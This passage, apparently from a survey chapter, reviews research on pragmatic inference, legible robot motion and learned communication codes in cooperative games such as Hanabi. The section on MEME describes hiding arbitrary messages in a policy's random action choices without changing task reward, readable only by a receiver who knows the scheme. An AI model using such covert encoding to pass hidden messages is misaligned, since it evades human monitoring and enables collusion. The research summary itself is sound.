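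In the harder game, the listener has to consider whether the speaker could have sent a clearer message. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) gives an example with three faces, one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with a hat and glasses. The speaker says "glasses", which fits two faces. Each of those faces has two true descriptions, so the listener can't choose between them by counting descriptions. But a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which fits only that face, while "moustache" would have been as ambiguous as "glasses". The speaker therefore probably means the face with glasses and a moustache.

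According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, the 51 listeners in Franke and Degen's analysis chose the intended object in 77% of simple games and 57% of hard ones. In each type of game, some listeners guessed between the two candidates and the rest chose correctly at least 75% of the time. A model in which people reasoned to different depths predicted the data better than one in which everyone was pragmatic, especially for listeners. Because a correct answer doesn't prove that someone reasoned pragmatically, *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* recommends asking participants about their strategies.

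This evidence supports giving an agent that deals with people at most one level of pragmatic reasoning. Milli and Dragan (2019) show in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in theory, a pair that reasons more deeply never does worse, but only if each is right about the other's depth. Each level also adds computation. In a task with many steps, the agent has to track how every action would change a belief that depends on the level below, and even the improved methods for CIRL games have to solve a kind of POMDP.

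### Senders that simulate the receiver

Simulating an observer's inference can also help two agents learn a code for explicit messages. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) studies games in which a sender sees the state and sends a message, and a receiver sees only the message and chooses an action. Both get the same reward, and messages carry no penalty.

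Ordinary learners can get stuck in such games, as the leader and follower did when they learned separately. In one three-state game, the best action in state 2 earns only slightly more reward than a safer action that also works in state 3. If the receiver learns to prefer the safer action, the sender gains nothing by using different messages for the two states.

Bhatt and Buro's sender chooses the message m that would make a Bayesian receiver most confident of the true state s:

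m = argmax P(m | s) / Σ P(m | s′) P(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′. If the sender's current policy uses the same message for two equally likely states, 2 and 3, that message would give the receiver a belief of only 0.50 in the true state. The method gives an unused message a score of 1, so the sender tries it. The receiver doesn't have to perform this inference and can learn by ordinary Q-learning.

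In the three-state game, every run reached an optimal code, most within about 300 rounds. The method also found the best solution in nearly all runs on 2,000 games with random rewards, more often than the other methods did. Half of these games had three states and half had 32.

The advantage was smaller in a harder task, in which one agent can see a treasure and the other has to fetch it. Bhatt and Buro had to approximate the inference there because there were too many possible histories. Agents that didn't communicate could earn at most 13 points. Agents with the simulated inference averaged 14.3, and ordinary learners averaged 11.6. But a method that rewards the sender for informative messages, much like the mutual-information bonus of Strouse and colleagues, averaged 16.5 in Bhatt and Buro's runs.

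Like the showing formula, Bhatt and Buro's formula doesn't account for the reward an agent loses by signalling, but this does no harm when sending messages doesn't reduce reward.

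## Codes that teams develop when trained together

Any follower that can compare routes can infer that a left veer means target A. Agents that train together can also give an action a meaning that no outsider could work out. In the two-robot example, one team might learn the low-step code that the mutual-information bonus favours, in which the leader veers left for A and goes straight for B. Another might learn the mirror image, in which the leader goes straight for A and veers right for B. Trips average 4.5 steps in both teams, but going straight means B in one and A in the other, only because each follower trained with its own leader.

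Such a meaning is a convention. Researchers measure how much a team depends on its conventions by comparing its self-play score, which agents get with the partners they trained with, and its cross-play score, which they get with partners from separate training runs. Suppose the leader that veers left for A meets the other team's follower, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 6. If the target is B, the leader goes straight and the follower heads for A, so the total is 10. If the target is A, the leader makes a move that this follower has never seen. Even if the follower guesses correctly, the average total over both targets is 7.5, which is worse than the average of 7 for a leader that always goes straight and leaves the follower to guess.

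### Hanabi

Much of the research on such codes uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a benchmark. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a pile from 1 to 5 in each colour and earns a point for each card it adds, so a perfect score is 25.

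On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every card in a partner's hand that matches it. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a pile. Playing a card that doesn't fit any pile loses one of the team's three lives. If the team loses all three, the game ends and the team scores 0 under the strict rules, although some researchers let it keep its points.

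The hint "green" shows the partner which cards are green. This information is grounded, meaning that even a hint picked at random would convey it. If both players expect hints to point to playable cards, the same hint also means "play this". Plays and discards carry information too, because the partner can consider why the player chose them over a hint.

### A belief that every player can compute

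When players interpret each other's moves, each has to model a partner who is also modelling them. Losey and colleagues avoided this circularity by using roles. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method, BAD, that instead uses a public belief. This is the set of probabilities that an outsider would give to the players' hands after seeing only the hints, the moves and the cards on the table. Every player can compute it and get the same result.

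A player who acted on the public belief alone would ignore the partner's cards, which the outsider can't see. BAD therefore adds an imaginary public agent that sees no hands but gives the acting player a rule covering every hand the partner might hold. The rule might be "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard your oldest card". The player looks at the partner's hand and follows the rule. Everyone knows the rule, so everyone can update the public belief b in the same way:

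b′(h) ∝ b(h) × 1[rule(h) = a]

h is what the acting player might have seen, and a is the action. The last term is 1 if the rule gives action a for h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the public belief gives the partner's newest card a 0.3 probability of being playable. A red hint raises that probability to 1, and a discard lowers it to 0. The coordinator in a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game gives the human a rule in much the same way.

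A rule's value depends partly on the actions it gives for hands the partner doesn't hold. If the rule gave a red hint for every hand, the hint would convey nothing beyond its grounded content. BAD trains a neural network to assign probabilities to rules, and the players use a shared random seed to draw the same rule. They can therefore try an unfamiliar rule during training without confusing each other.

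The two-player game has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of opening hands, too many to track a probability for each pair. Foerster and colleagues instead keep separate probabilities for each card and estimate each update from a sample of possible hands, using 3,000 hands during training and 20,000 in the final test.

When teams could keep their points, their best agent averaged 24.17 over 100,000 two-player games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. FireFlower, the best hand-written program they found, averaged 23.37. Under the strict rules, the agent averaged 23.92 and FireFlower 22.56. A recurrent network that received beliefs based only on hints and card counts averaged 23.92 under the more lenient rules, so interpreting moves explicitly added about a quarter of a point. There was little room for a larger gain, since even players who cheat by looking at their own cards average about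 24.9.

Some of the agents' conventions are easy to spot. After a red or yellow hint, the partner played its newest card more than 80% of the time, whatever the card's colour. The agents also sometimes gave up a life to pass on information by playing a card they knew wouldn't fit. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information the agents had about their hands came from conventions, and the rest from hints and card counts.

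### How exploration blurs the message

BAD's players can explore together because they always know the current rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent explores by sometimes choosing an action at random, and its partner can't tell which actions were random. A common scheme takes the greedy action, the one the agent currently rates highest, with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any of the n available actions. The probability of action a is then

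P(a | h) = (1 − ε) × 1[a = greedy action for h] + ε / n

A two-player Hanabi agent has up to 20 actions, since it can play or discard any of five cards or give one of ten hints. Suppose it reserves one action for a situation that has a probability of 0.01, but explores by choosing uniformly among all 20 actions with probability 0.1. It then takes the reserved action with probability 0.905 in the rare situation and 0.005 in any other. A partner who sees that action should give the rare situation a probability of only about 0.65, compared with 1 if there were no exploration. This uncertainty gives the partner less reason to respond to the signal, and the first agent less reason to send it.

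*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) removes this uncertainty by having each agent choose both a greedy action and an exploratory action on each turn during training. The game carries out the exploratory action, while the partner also receives the greedy action as an extra input. The partner can then learn from the greedy action even when the agent plays a different one. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the partner sees the greedy action directly and no longer needs the extra input.

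The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) uses a recurrent network that learns to interpret the moves, instead of calculating a public belief. This makes SAD simpler than BAD and less dependent on expert knowledge of the game. The table gives average scores under the strict rules over 13 training runs. The VDN agent is the same as the SAD agent except that it doesn't receive its partners' greedy actions.

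| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 | 23.02 | 21.99 | 20.60 |
| VDN | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| SAD | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |

Showing the greedy action helped most with five players and made no real difference with three. In the two-player game, the best SAD agent, which also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable, averaged 24.08, compared with 23.92 for BAD. But Hu and Foerster's best independent Q-learning agent averaged 23.97, so their training setup probably accounts for much of the improvement over BAD. Training under the more lenient scoring also put BAD at a disadvantage.

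With three to five players, all these methods do worse than some hand-written codes, which use each hint to inform every teammate at once and get nearly perfect scores. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD may miss such codes because it doesn't deliberately explore different conventions.

### Encoding any message in ordinary actions

In Hanabi, players exchange information about the game, but a code can also carry a message unrelated to the task. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2021) studies a sender that receives a message and then carries out an unrelated task. The receiver watches the whole task and guesses the message. Both get the task reward, plus a bonus ζ if the guess is right.

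In the smallest example, there are two equally likely messages, and the sender can take an action worth 4, 3 or 0. If it always takes the best action, the receiver can only guess the message, and is right half the time, so the expected total is 4 + ζ/2. If it takes the best action for one message and the second-best for the other, the expected total is 3.5 + ζ. Signalling is worthwhile when ζ is above 1. Agents that learn separately may never discover this code, for the same reason that the leader and follower got stuck.

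Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, first trains a policy that earns a high reward but leaves some of its choices to chance. It then uses those random choices to carry the message. Suppose the policy takes the best action with probability 0.75 and the second-best with probability 0.25, and the sender has two equally likely messages. For the first message, the sender always takes the best action. For the second, it takes each action half the time. The overall probabilities stay the same, so the expected task reward doesn't change. A receiver that sees the second-best action knows the message was the second, and one that sees the best action gives the first message a probability of 0.67.

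The sender repeats this at each step, starting from the receiver's latest belief, so a long task can carry a long message. Pairing messages with actions in this way is called minimum entropy coupling. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) explains that the pairing with the lowest joint entropy conveys the most information without changing how often each message or action occurs. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but Sokota and colleagues use a fast method that comes within one bit of the lowest possible entropy.

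Sending the message reduces reward only as much as making the policy random does, and many tasks have several moves that are about equally good. Sokota and colleagues encoded black-and-white images in the actions of agents playing the video game Pong or balancing a pole on a cart. The receiver recovered the images without errors, and the sender earned the maximum reward or close to it. Performance declined gradually when they added noise to the sender's actions. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) extends the method to senders that receive the message through a limited channel.

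Legible behaviour can inform an observer who has never met the agent, but MEME's receiver needs to know the sender's exact policy and how it pairs messages with actions. Sokota and colleagues give the receiver both in advance. Agents in Hanabi develop their codes by training together. Neither kind of code helps a partner who doesn't already know it.

### Teams that fail with other partners

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how poorly agents play with partners they did not train with in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They trained 12 SAD agents, using four versions of the neural network and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points in two-player Hanabi with their training partners, but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

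Other-Play prevents some of these conventions by using the symmetries of a task. In Hanabi, swapping colours changes nothing about the rules, so no colour is naturally suited to mean "play your newest card". During training, Other-Play gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours. One agent's red may be the other's blue, so a code that depends on particular colours stops working. In general, the method looks for the policy π that performs best with a randomly relabelled copy of itself:

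maximise E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here J is the expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged.

The two-robot example has a similar symmetry, because swapping left with right and A with B leaves the totals unchanged. The two teams at the start of the section have mirror-image codes. If half of a leader's partners used the mirrored code, either code would average a total of at least 6. A leader that veers towards the target in both cases has a total of 5 with every partner, so Other-Play would choose this policy. Its total is half a step higher than that of the more efficient code, but a stranger could also read its signals.

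The next table shows how Other-Play affects SAD agents in Hanabi. The extra prediction task trains an agent to predict whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | With own training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

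Other-Play barely changed agents' scores with their training partners, so we can't tell from those scores whether an agent will cope with other partners. Cross-play scores also depend on how different the partners are. Hu and colleagues mention another self-play agent that averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds.

They used that agent in a small test with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with it and one with their best Other-Play agent, without being told anything about either. The self-play agent had scored well with near-copies of itself, but with people it averaged 9.15 points and lost all its lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points with people and lost all its lives in 45% of games.

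Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries, and it can't prevent a code that respects them. For instance, one SAD agent with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also show that when several incompatible policies are equally good under Other-Play, separately trained agents may choose different ones. They prove that a tie-breaking rule solves this, but such a rule is itself arbitrary, and the research was trying to avoid arbitrary choices. They conclude that the formal problem Other-Play addresses doesn't fully capture the goal of coordinating with strangers.

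### Starting from a partner who means nothing

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents agents from inventing meanings for their actions. An off-belief agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but expects the policy it is learning, π₁, to choose all future actions. If π₀ picks actions at random, the agent learns from a green hint only which cards are green, because a random player would have been equally likely to give that hint whether or not a card was playable. The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts.

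The algorithm first learns to predict the agent's hidden cards, assuming that π₀ made all earlier moves. At each turn, it samples a possible hand from these predictions, tries the agent's action in that imagined game, and simulates the partner's reply under π₁. The agent learns from the reward in the imagined game, while the real game continues separately. Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to a single π₁ if the agent's choices follow a softmax with a fixed temperature and players take turns. Separate training runs should therefore end with the same policy.

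The resulting policy can then serve as π₀ for another round of training. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 agent, and so on. The first three levels can be worked out for the two-robot example, with a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 6 for a wrong guess:

| Level | Leader's probability of veering left, target A | Follower's belief in A after a left veer |
|---|---|---|
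| 1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

The level-1 follower learns nothing from a veer, because it assumes a random leader, which would veer left equally often for either target. It resembles the literal listener in models of language, who knows what "green" means but doesn't consider why the speaker said it. A literal observer of actions does more, since it assumes that the leader is trying to reach its target. In this example, the level-2 follower is the literal observer and the level-3 follower is the pragmatic one.

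The levels differ from ordinary best-response reasoning, in which each agent expects its partner to stay one level below. The difference matters in a game where Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code, which earns 10 points with their own partners but loses 10 with about half of the others. An agent that expects its partner to keep acting at random ends the game. A level-1 off-belief agent lets Bob see the pet because it expects him to use what he sees, and it earns 5 points with every partner.

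In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also paired each agent with a network trained to imitate people's moves in online games. The SAD agents came from the 2020 study and had different networks.

| Method | With own training partner | With separately trained partners | With imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
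| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A team with no conventions can score nearly 21, so the arbitrary codes of self-play add only about three points. Level 4 recovers those points and loses almost nothing when it switches partners. When the partner is an agent that imitates people, most of the gain comes from level 2. In the three-player game, level 2 is the best partner for these agents. Level 4 also does worse than level 2 with an agent that relies on number hints. These results fit the evidence from reference games that few people reason many levels deep.

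Off-belief agents don't adapt to a partner during a game, whereas people can start a new convention after a few turns. Off-belief learning also needs an artificial order of play when agents act simultaneously, and that order may affect the policy.

### Newer tests, people and language models

Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained with the same code but different random seeds, while agents from separate developers would differ in many small details. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details matter. They trained agents with 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their own partners. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the differences in code hardly mattered. However, all the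 versions were one team's variations on a single learning algorithm, and Wolski and colleagues leave other games and off-belief learning to future work.

Tests with people are still harder to run and compare. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides substitutes for human partners, which were trained to imitate play from more than 100,000 human games and then improved with reinforcement learning. Researchers who register their experiments in advance can test their agents against these substitutes online. The challenge also released 3,079 human games for training. The substitutes make results easier to compare, but they can't show how a person would react to an unfamiliar agent over several games.

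Language models have been weaker Hanabi players than specialised agents, even though they might be expected to share people's conventions because they learned from human text. In *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), small models trained on Hanabi games averaged about 10 points over 1,200 games, with a best score of 23. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) found that prompted and fine-tuned language models fell short of the best reinforcement learning agents.

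Models that reason at length before answering do better. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), where models had to work out for themselves what each hint implied, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3 when every player on the team was the same model. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-mini players scored between these two figures, without the collapse seen in SAD agents. One reason is probably that the models had not trained together on the game, so they had no private code that a new partner could fail to understand. The evidence is preliminary, and both models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

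A language model may still have to choose between equally good codes. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with a small card game that Foerster and colleagues used for BAD. The original game has only one best joint policy, so two perfect players would agree even if they had never met. The new version makes the payoffs symmetrical, so two opposite codes are equally good. Players who can't tell which code their partner will use can choose a safe option.

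## What happens when the observer is misjudged

Two agents with clashing codes fail because each is wrong about how the other will read its moves. Agents without a code can fail for the same reason. When the leader veers left, it relies on an observer model that may be wrong about which targets the follower considers, how efficient the follower expects the leader to be, or what the follower can see. The follower also relies on a model of the leader, and may be wrong about whether the leader is trying to inform it. Researchers call such a mismatch between a model and the behaviour it describes misspecification.

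### Errors in the two-robot example

Suppose the follower also considers a third target, C, which lies further left than A, and the leader doesn't know this. A trip to C has a total cost of 4 if the leader first veers left, 5 if it goes straight and 7 if it veers right. With β = 1 and equal priors for the three targets, the follower ends up with these beliefs:

| Leader's first move | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
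|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Veer left | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Veering left adds one step to the route to A but none to the route to C, so the follower takes it as a sign that the leader is heading to C. The leader expected the detour to raise the follower's belief in A to 0.88, but the belief is only 0.26, lower than the 0.42 it would have been if the leader had gone straight.

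People consider goals that a designer would leave off the list. For example, one person thought the agent on the frozen lake was concerned about safety. Hilpert and colleagues see this as part of a broader problem, in which users project goals onto an agent that it doesn't have.

The leader can also misjudge the rationality parameter β. A follower with β = 0.25 expects leaders to waste many steps, so a left veer raises its belief in A only to 0.62. The detour is then worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong guess exceeds about 8 steps, compared with 2.6 at β = 1. A fourfold error in β is plausible because the values that best fitted people's judgements in Baker and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.5 to 5.

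The next table shows the average total for a leader heading to A when a wrong guess adds 6 steps and the follower guesses in proportion to its beliefs. In the last row, the follower misses the first move and keeps its prior of 0.50.

| The follower | Leader goes straight | Leader veers left |
|---|---|---|
| Is as the leader assumes | 7.00 | 5.72 |
| Also considers C | 7.47 | 9.44 |
| Has β = 0.25 | 7.00 | 7.27 |
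| Can't see the first move | 7.00 | 8.00 |

Overlooking C does by far the most harm, because it makes the signal point to the wrong target. Misjudging β changes only the strength of the evidence, because a left veer favours A over B whenever β is above 0.

A leader can also be too cautious. If it wrongly expects the follower to consider C, or to have a β of 0.25, it goes straight and ends up with 7.00 steps when 5.72 was possible. For β, this is the worse mistake, since it adds 1.28 steps, while wrongly assuming β = 1 adds only 0.27.

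### What the observer can't see

If a robot arm swings out to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand of two bottles, someone watching from the side will barely notice. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, therefore project the arm's path and the possible goals onto the flat picture that the observer sees, and calculate legibility there. From the side, the farther bottle looks higher, so an arm reaching for it exaggerates its motion upwards instead.

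Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with a simulated arm seen from two angles, and collected 278 responses. People guessed the goal correctly 20% of the time when the robot had planned for an observer who sees everything, and 44% of the time when it had planned for their viewpoint. They suggest that from some angles the arm alone may not be enough to show the goal, and that the robot could also move its head and torso.

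A signal planned for the right viewpoint can also create a new ambiguity. In another of their tests, a moving point rose to show that it was heading for the more distant goal, then came down as it approached. Several participants thought it was changing goals.

Exaggerating a movement while the observer's view is blocked wastes effort. In the model used by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the observer estimates where the hidden robot might be from where it disappeared and how long ago. The robot's actual path while hidden doesn't affect this estimate, so it can go straight there and use the saved effort to exaggerate more where people can see it. In a test with 94 people, a point passed behind a screen with a small window. The path planned for an observer with an unblocked view missed the window, while the path that accounted for the screen went through it and was significantly more legible. The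 difference in legibility arose mostly while the point was behind the screen and had nearly disappeared once it came out.

These tests compared two exaggerated movements, so they don't show whether an exaggeration planned for the wrong viewpoint is worse than no exaggeration. *Legible Robot Pointing* reports three user studies in which optimising a robot's pointing gesture for legibility never made it less clear, though the size of the benefit depended on the viewpoint. For pointing, at least, an exaggeration planned for the wrong viewpoint seems more likely to be useless than misleading.

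A mobile robot can also try to stay in view. When calculating legibility, the planner in *Legibot* (2024) ignores parts of the path that the observer can't see. It also adds a penalty for leaving the observer's field of view. Like the planner by Lepers and colleagues for observers with a partial view, it requires information about what the observer can see. If the leader in the two-robot example has only the probability that the follower is watching, and the penalty for a wrong guess is still 6, veering is worthwhile when that probability is above about 0.44.

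### When the observer expects to be taught

An observer can also be wrong about why an agent acts. Milli and Dragan study this with a robot that watches a human to learn what she wants. In their example, the robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a human who is just walking somewhere uses each equally often, while one who is teaching the robot always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

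Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees her walk on the pavement. A literal robot expects this with probability 1 if the grass is forbidden and 0.5 if it is allowed, so its belief that the grass is forbidden rises to 2/3. A pragmatic robot assumes that she is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed, so it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, or nearly certain if it accounts for occasional slips. If she was just walking, not teaching, the pragmatic robot may well be wrong.

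The same thing can happen to the follower in the earlier example where a wall blocks the right veer. If a leader bound for A goes straight without trying to signal anything, a pragmatic follower takes the lack of a left veer as a sign of B and ends up with a less accurate belief than a literal follower would.

To see what such errors cost, suppose that using the grass earns the robot 3 points if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, while the pavement earns nothing. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot still tries the grass, because a 1/3 chance of gaining 3 outweighs a 2/3 chance of losing 1. The pragmatic robot stays off it. The average results are:

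| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human is teaching | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Human is just walking | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The worst result comes from a pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that no pairing of these four players can do worse than this one in any common-payoff game, which is a game where both players always receive the same payoff. Let U be that payoff, H₀ and H₁ the literal and teaching humans, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic robots. The proof has three steps:

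1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is the best reply to a human who teaches.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a human who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores its need to learn.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best reply to a literal human.

Together, these results show that a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human performs worst. So if the robot is going to misjudge the human, it is safer to assume that a teacher isn't teaching than to assume that someone who isn't teaching is.

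The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, and that the real human behaves exactly like one of the two models. The human, however, may be irrational in any way, as long as her teaching doesn't lower the payoff when the robot is literal. The payoff can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's inference.

The literal robot has the better worst case, but whether a robot should be literal also depends on how often people teach and how much the pragmatic robot gains when they do. With the payoffs above, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of humans are teaching.

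### A test with human teachers

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the Do and Show groups' demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. After each demonstration, the robot guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As expected from the proof, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching.

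But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although the difference was not significant. When the researchers replaced these people with simulated humans who followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected. The problem was therefore that real teachers deviated from the model.

Milli and Dragan attribute this to variation among people. In the group that was only doing the task, the literal model fit 89.7% of participants better than the teaching model did. In the teaching group, the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0%, so some people asked to teach may have simply done the task. In a simulation where 70% of the humans taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

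Another version let each simulated person mix the two kinds of behaviour from step to step. When everyone used the teaching policy half the time, the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. The robot's accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real participant, so differences between people mattered more than the average mixture.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one in the simulations. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also deviate from the teaching model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot performs better despite those deviations too. The evidence comes from one experiment with 60 people on small grids.

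### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of its teachers, its inferences did not improve. They used the mixture of teaching and doing, which predicted people's moves far better than either model alone.

A model that predicts an agent's moves well can still be a poor guide to the goal behind them. Suppose a leader bound for A goes straight 90% of the time, veers left 9% of the time and veers right 1% of the time, with left and right reversed for B. One model of this leader assigns 90% to going straight and 5% to each veer, whatever the target. Another assigns 50% to going straight, 45% to the veer towards the target and 5% to the other. The first predicts the leader's moves better because it has the right probability for the most common one. But a follower that uses it learns nothing from a left veer, while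 one that uses the second correctly becomes 90% sure of A. The inference depends on how the probability of a move differs between goals, and the first model gives each move the same probability for both.

Milli and Dragan prove the general point with a different example, which has two possible goals, three actions and nine observations. Their first model makes these observations four times as probable as the second does, but assigns a lower probability to the true goals, 0.125 compared with 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent that would reverse this last comparison, but the probabilities in its tables support the claim.) The example partly depends on a wrong prior, which treats the goals as equally likely although one appears twice as often as the other in the data. The second model's errors happen to compensate for this.

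### How much a small error matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what a learner infers from it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for a learner that infers a reward from demonstrations. It measures the error in the learner's model by the KL divergence between the human's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

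Their first result shows that, for any set of demonstrations with a continuous range of actions, a human could behave almost identically to the model and still have a reward that the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Because a single exact action makes up a negligible part of a continuous range, the human's probabilities can differ drastically from the model's at exactly the demonstrated actions while her behaviour stays almost the same everywhere else. A real person is unlikely to deviate from the model in precisely this way.

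Their second result rules out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. The expected error then has a limit:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the average covers the situations the human encounters. Reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the typical size of the reward error. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption. They warn that someone who relied on the limit in such a case could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

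In simulations, the reward error grew steadily with the error in the learner's model of the human. The simulated humans underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, cared too much about immediate rewards, or were still learning the task. The researchers then asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that expected near-perfect piloting was wrong about where they wanted to land. The learner's estimate improved as the researchers made its model more like the people's real behaviour. However, they pooled the ten people's landings into a single policy, so this test leaves out the individual differences that caused trouble for Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot.

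Hong and colleagues are optimistic that better models will lead to better inferences, but their formula guarantees only that the upper limit on the error falls as the model improves. The error itself can still rise after a slight improvement, so the two papers are compatible.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from several standard models, including the Boltzmann policy, before the error exceeds a chosen threshold. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to how much of the misspecification a designer would have to remove before the inferences became reliable.

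The type of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that irrational behaviour sometimes makes a reward easier to infer, if the robot knows the kind of irrationality. Treating every human as a Boltzmann agent harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she values them about equally.

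Signals are especially vulnerable to small errors because they are usually rare moves. At β = 2, a follower that sees a left veer believes in A with probability 0.98. If the follower also thinks that the leader picks a move at random 5% of the time, it expects the leader to go straight about as often as before, but its belief in A after a left veer falls to 0.87 because the veer could plausibly have been random.

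### Language models that reason to different depths

Mismatched depths of reasoning also cause problems for agents built on language models. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave such agents fixed levels of reasoning. A level-0 agent doesn't model its partner's reasoning, a level-1 agent expects a level-0 partner, and a level-2 agent expects a level-1 partner. Two agents are matched if their levels differ by one, because the higher-level agent is then right about its partner's level.

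In the simplest game, the agents repeatedly choose A or B and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice and see only each other's last move. Over 15 rounds, matched pairs earned the maximum of 75 points and mismatched pairs earned 0. For instance, two level-1 agents each expect the other to switch after a failure, so neither switches. Results were similar in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. Matched pairs took about 44 to 51 steps and mismatched pairs about 84 to 100, with 100 counted as failure.

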